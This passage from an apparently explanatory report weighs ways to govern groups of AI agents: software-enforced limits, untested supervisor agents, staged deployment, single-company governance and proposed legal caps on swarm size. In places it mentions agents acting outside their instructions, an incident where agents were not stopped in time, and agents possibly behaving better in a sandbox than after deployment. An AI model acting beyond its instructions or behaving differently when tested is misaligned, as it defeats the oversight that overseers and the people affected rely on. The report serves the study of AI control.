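The manufacturer could also change the system so that it no longer depends on the unsupported claims. A software-enforced weekly limit on total orders would greatly reduce the need to predict how the agents behave as a group. If the payment system refused large payments without a manager's signature, it would matter less whether the agents chose to wait for one. The manufacturer could drop the second supervisor, or keep it without relying on it. The resulting system would be less flexible and save less money, but most of its safety case would rest on ordinary software that engineers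 know how to test. Suppliers' agents are harder to guard against by redesigning the system, because a supplier can start using one without telling anyone.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

The evidence for most of these designs is years behind the use of agents, and people disagree about what to do in the meantime.

One approach is to deploy in stages, with controls, and learn from the results. Some failures appear only in use, so waiting for full proof could delay deployment indefinitely. Refusing an untested safeguard can also leave something worse in place, such as agents with no supervisor or a tired manager who approves everything. Bariach and Law warn that agents without shared rules default to a "digital state of nature", in which one agent's good intentions give little assurance about how others will act.

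This argument works well for a safeguard that can only block actions, but less well if the company uses the safeguard to justify giving its agents more freedom, because a false sense of security could then leave the company worse off. A reasonable compromise would be to install the untested supervisor but keep the agents' permissions as tight as they would be without it, until a trial shows that it works.

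Caution also has a drawback. According to Reid and colleagues, many agent systems never get past the experimental phase because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot list in advance. Reid and colleagues suggest that assessors could approve an agent's plans one at a time, or let it build up a record as an apprentice does. They acknowledge that an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held accountable for what it does.

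A more cautious approach is to use agents only under singular governance, where one company can test the whole group in advance and stop it if necessary. This would also avoid relying on the designs for open environments, which are the least tested. But the Hugging Face incident began under singular governance, and OpenAI did not stop its agents in time, although it had the power to. Having one organisation in charge therefore helps only if it monitors its agents. The restriction would also give up most of the benefits of agents that trade between companies.

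Others want legal limits. *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) links those calls to agents acting outside their instructions. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Tom Davenport, who co-wrote an early book on AI agents, argues that governments should outlaw large swarms. He believes that agents need a human in the loop and that this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He thinks no person or team could keep track of what a larger group is doing.

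The grading table gives Davenport's position some support, since no design for controlling large groups has survived an independent attack at scale. The argument about worse defaults assumes that large groups will run whether or not anyone can control them, but an enforced ban would prevent them from running at all. An inspector can also count agents before any harm occurs, which is easier than judging whether they are safe.

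The number of agents is a crude measure of danger. Yee and Koh found very little coordination among 90,000 agents on Moltbook, while a few agents with access to a payment system could do serious damage. A limit of ten agents would have ruled out OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, where a program could check the answer. Companies might evade the limit by giving each agent more work or by dividing a swarm among subsidiaries. Ten companies with nine agents each could form a group of 90 without any company breaking the law.

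A less sweeping law could tie the permitted size of a group of agents to the evidence for its safeguards. A company that wanted to run 1,000 agents with access to the internet or to payments would first have to run 1,000 in a sandbox and let outsiders attack its controls. That would keep much of what Davenport wants, because large groups would be illegal until somebody had shown how to control them. It would also give companies a reason to pay for the trials that are missing today. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as passing, and agents might behave better in the sandbox than after deployment.
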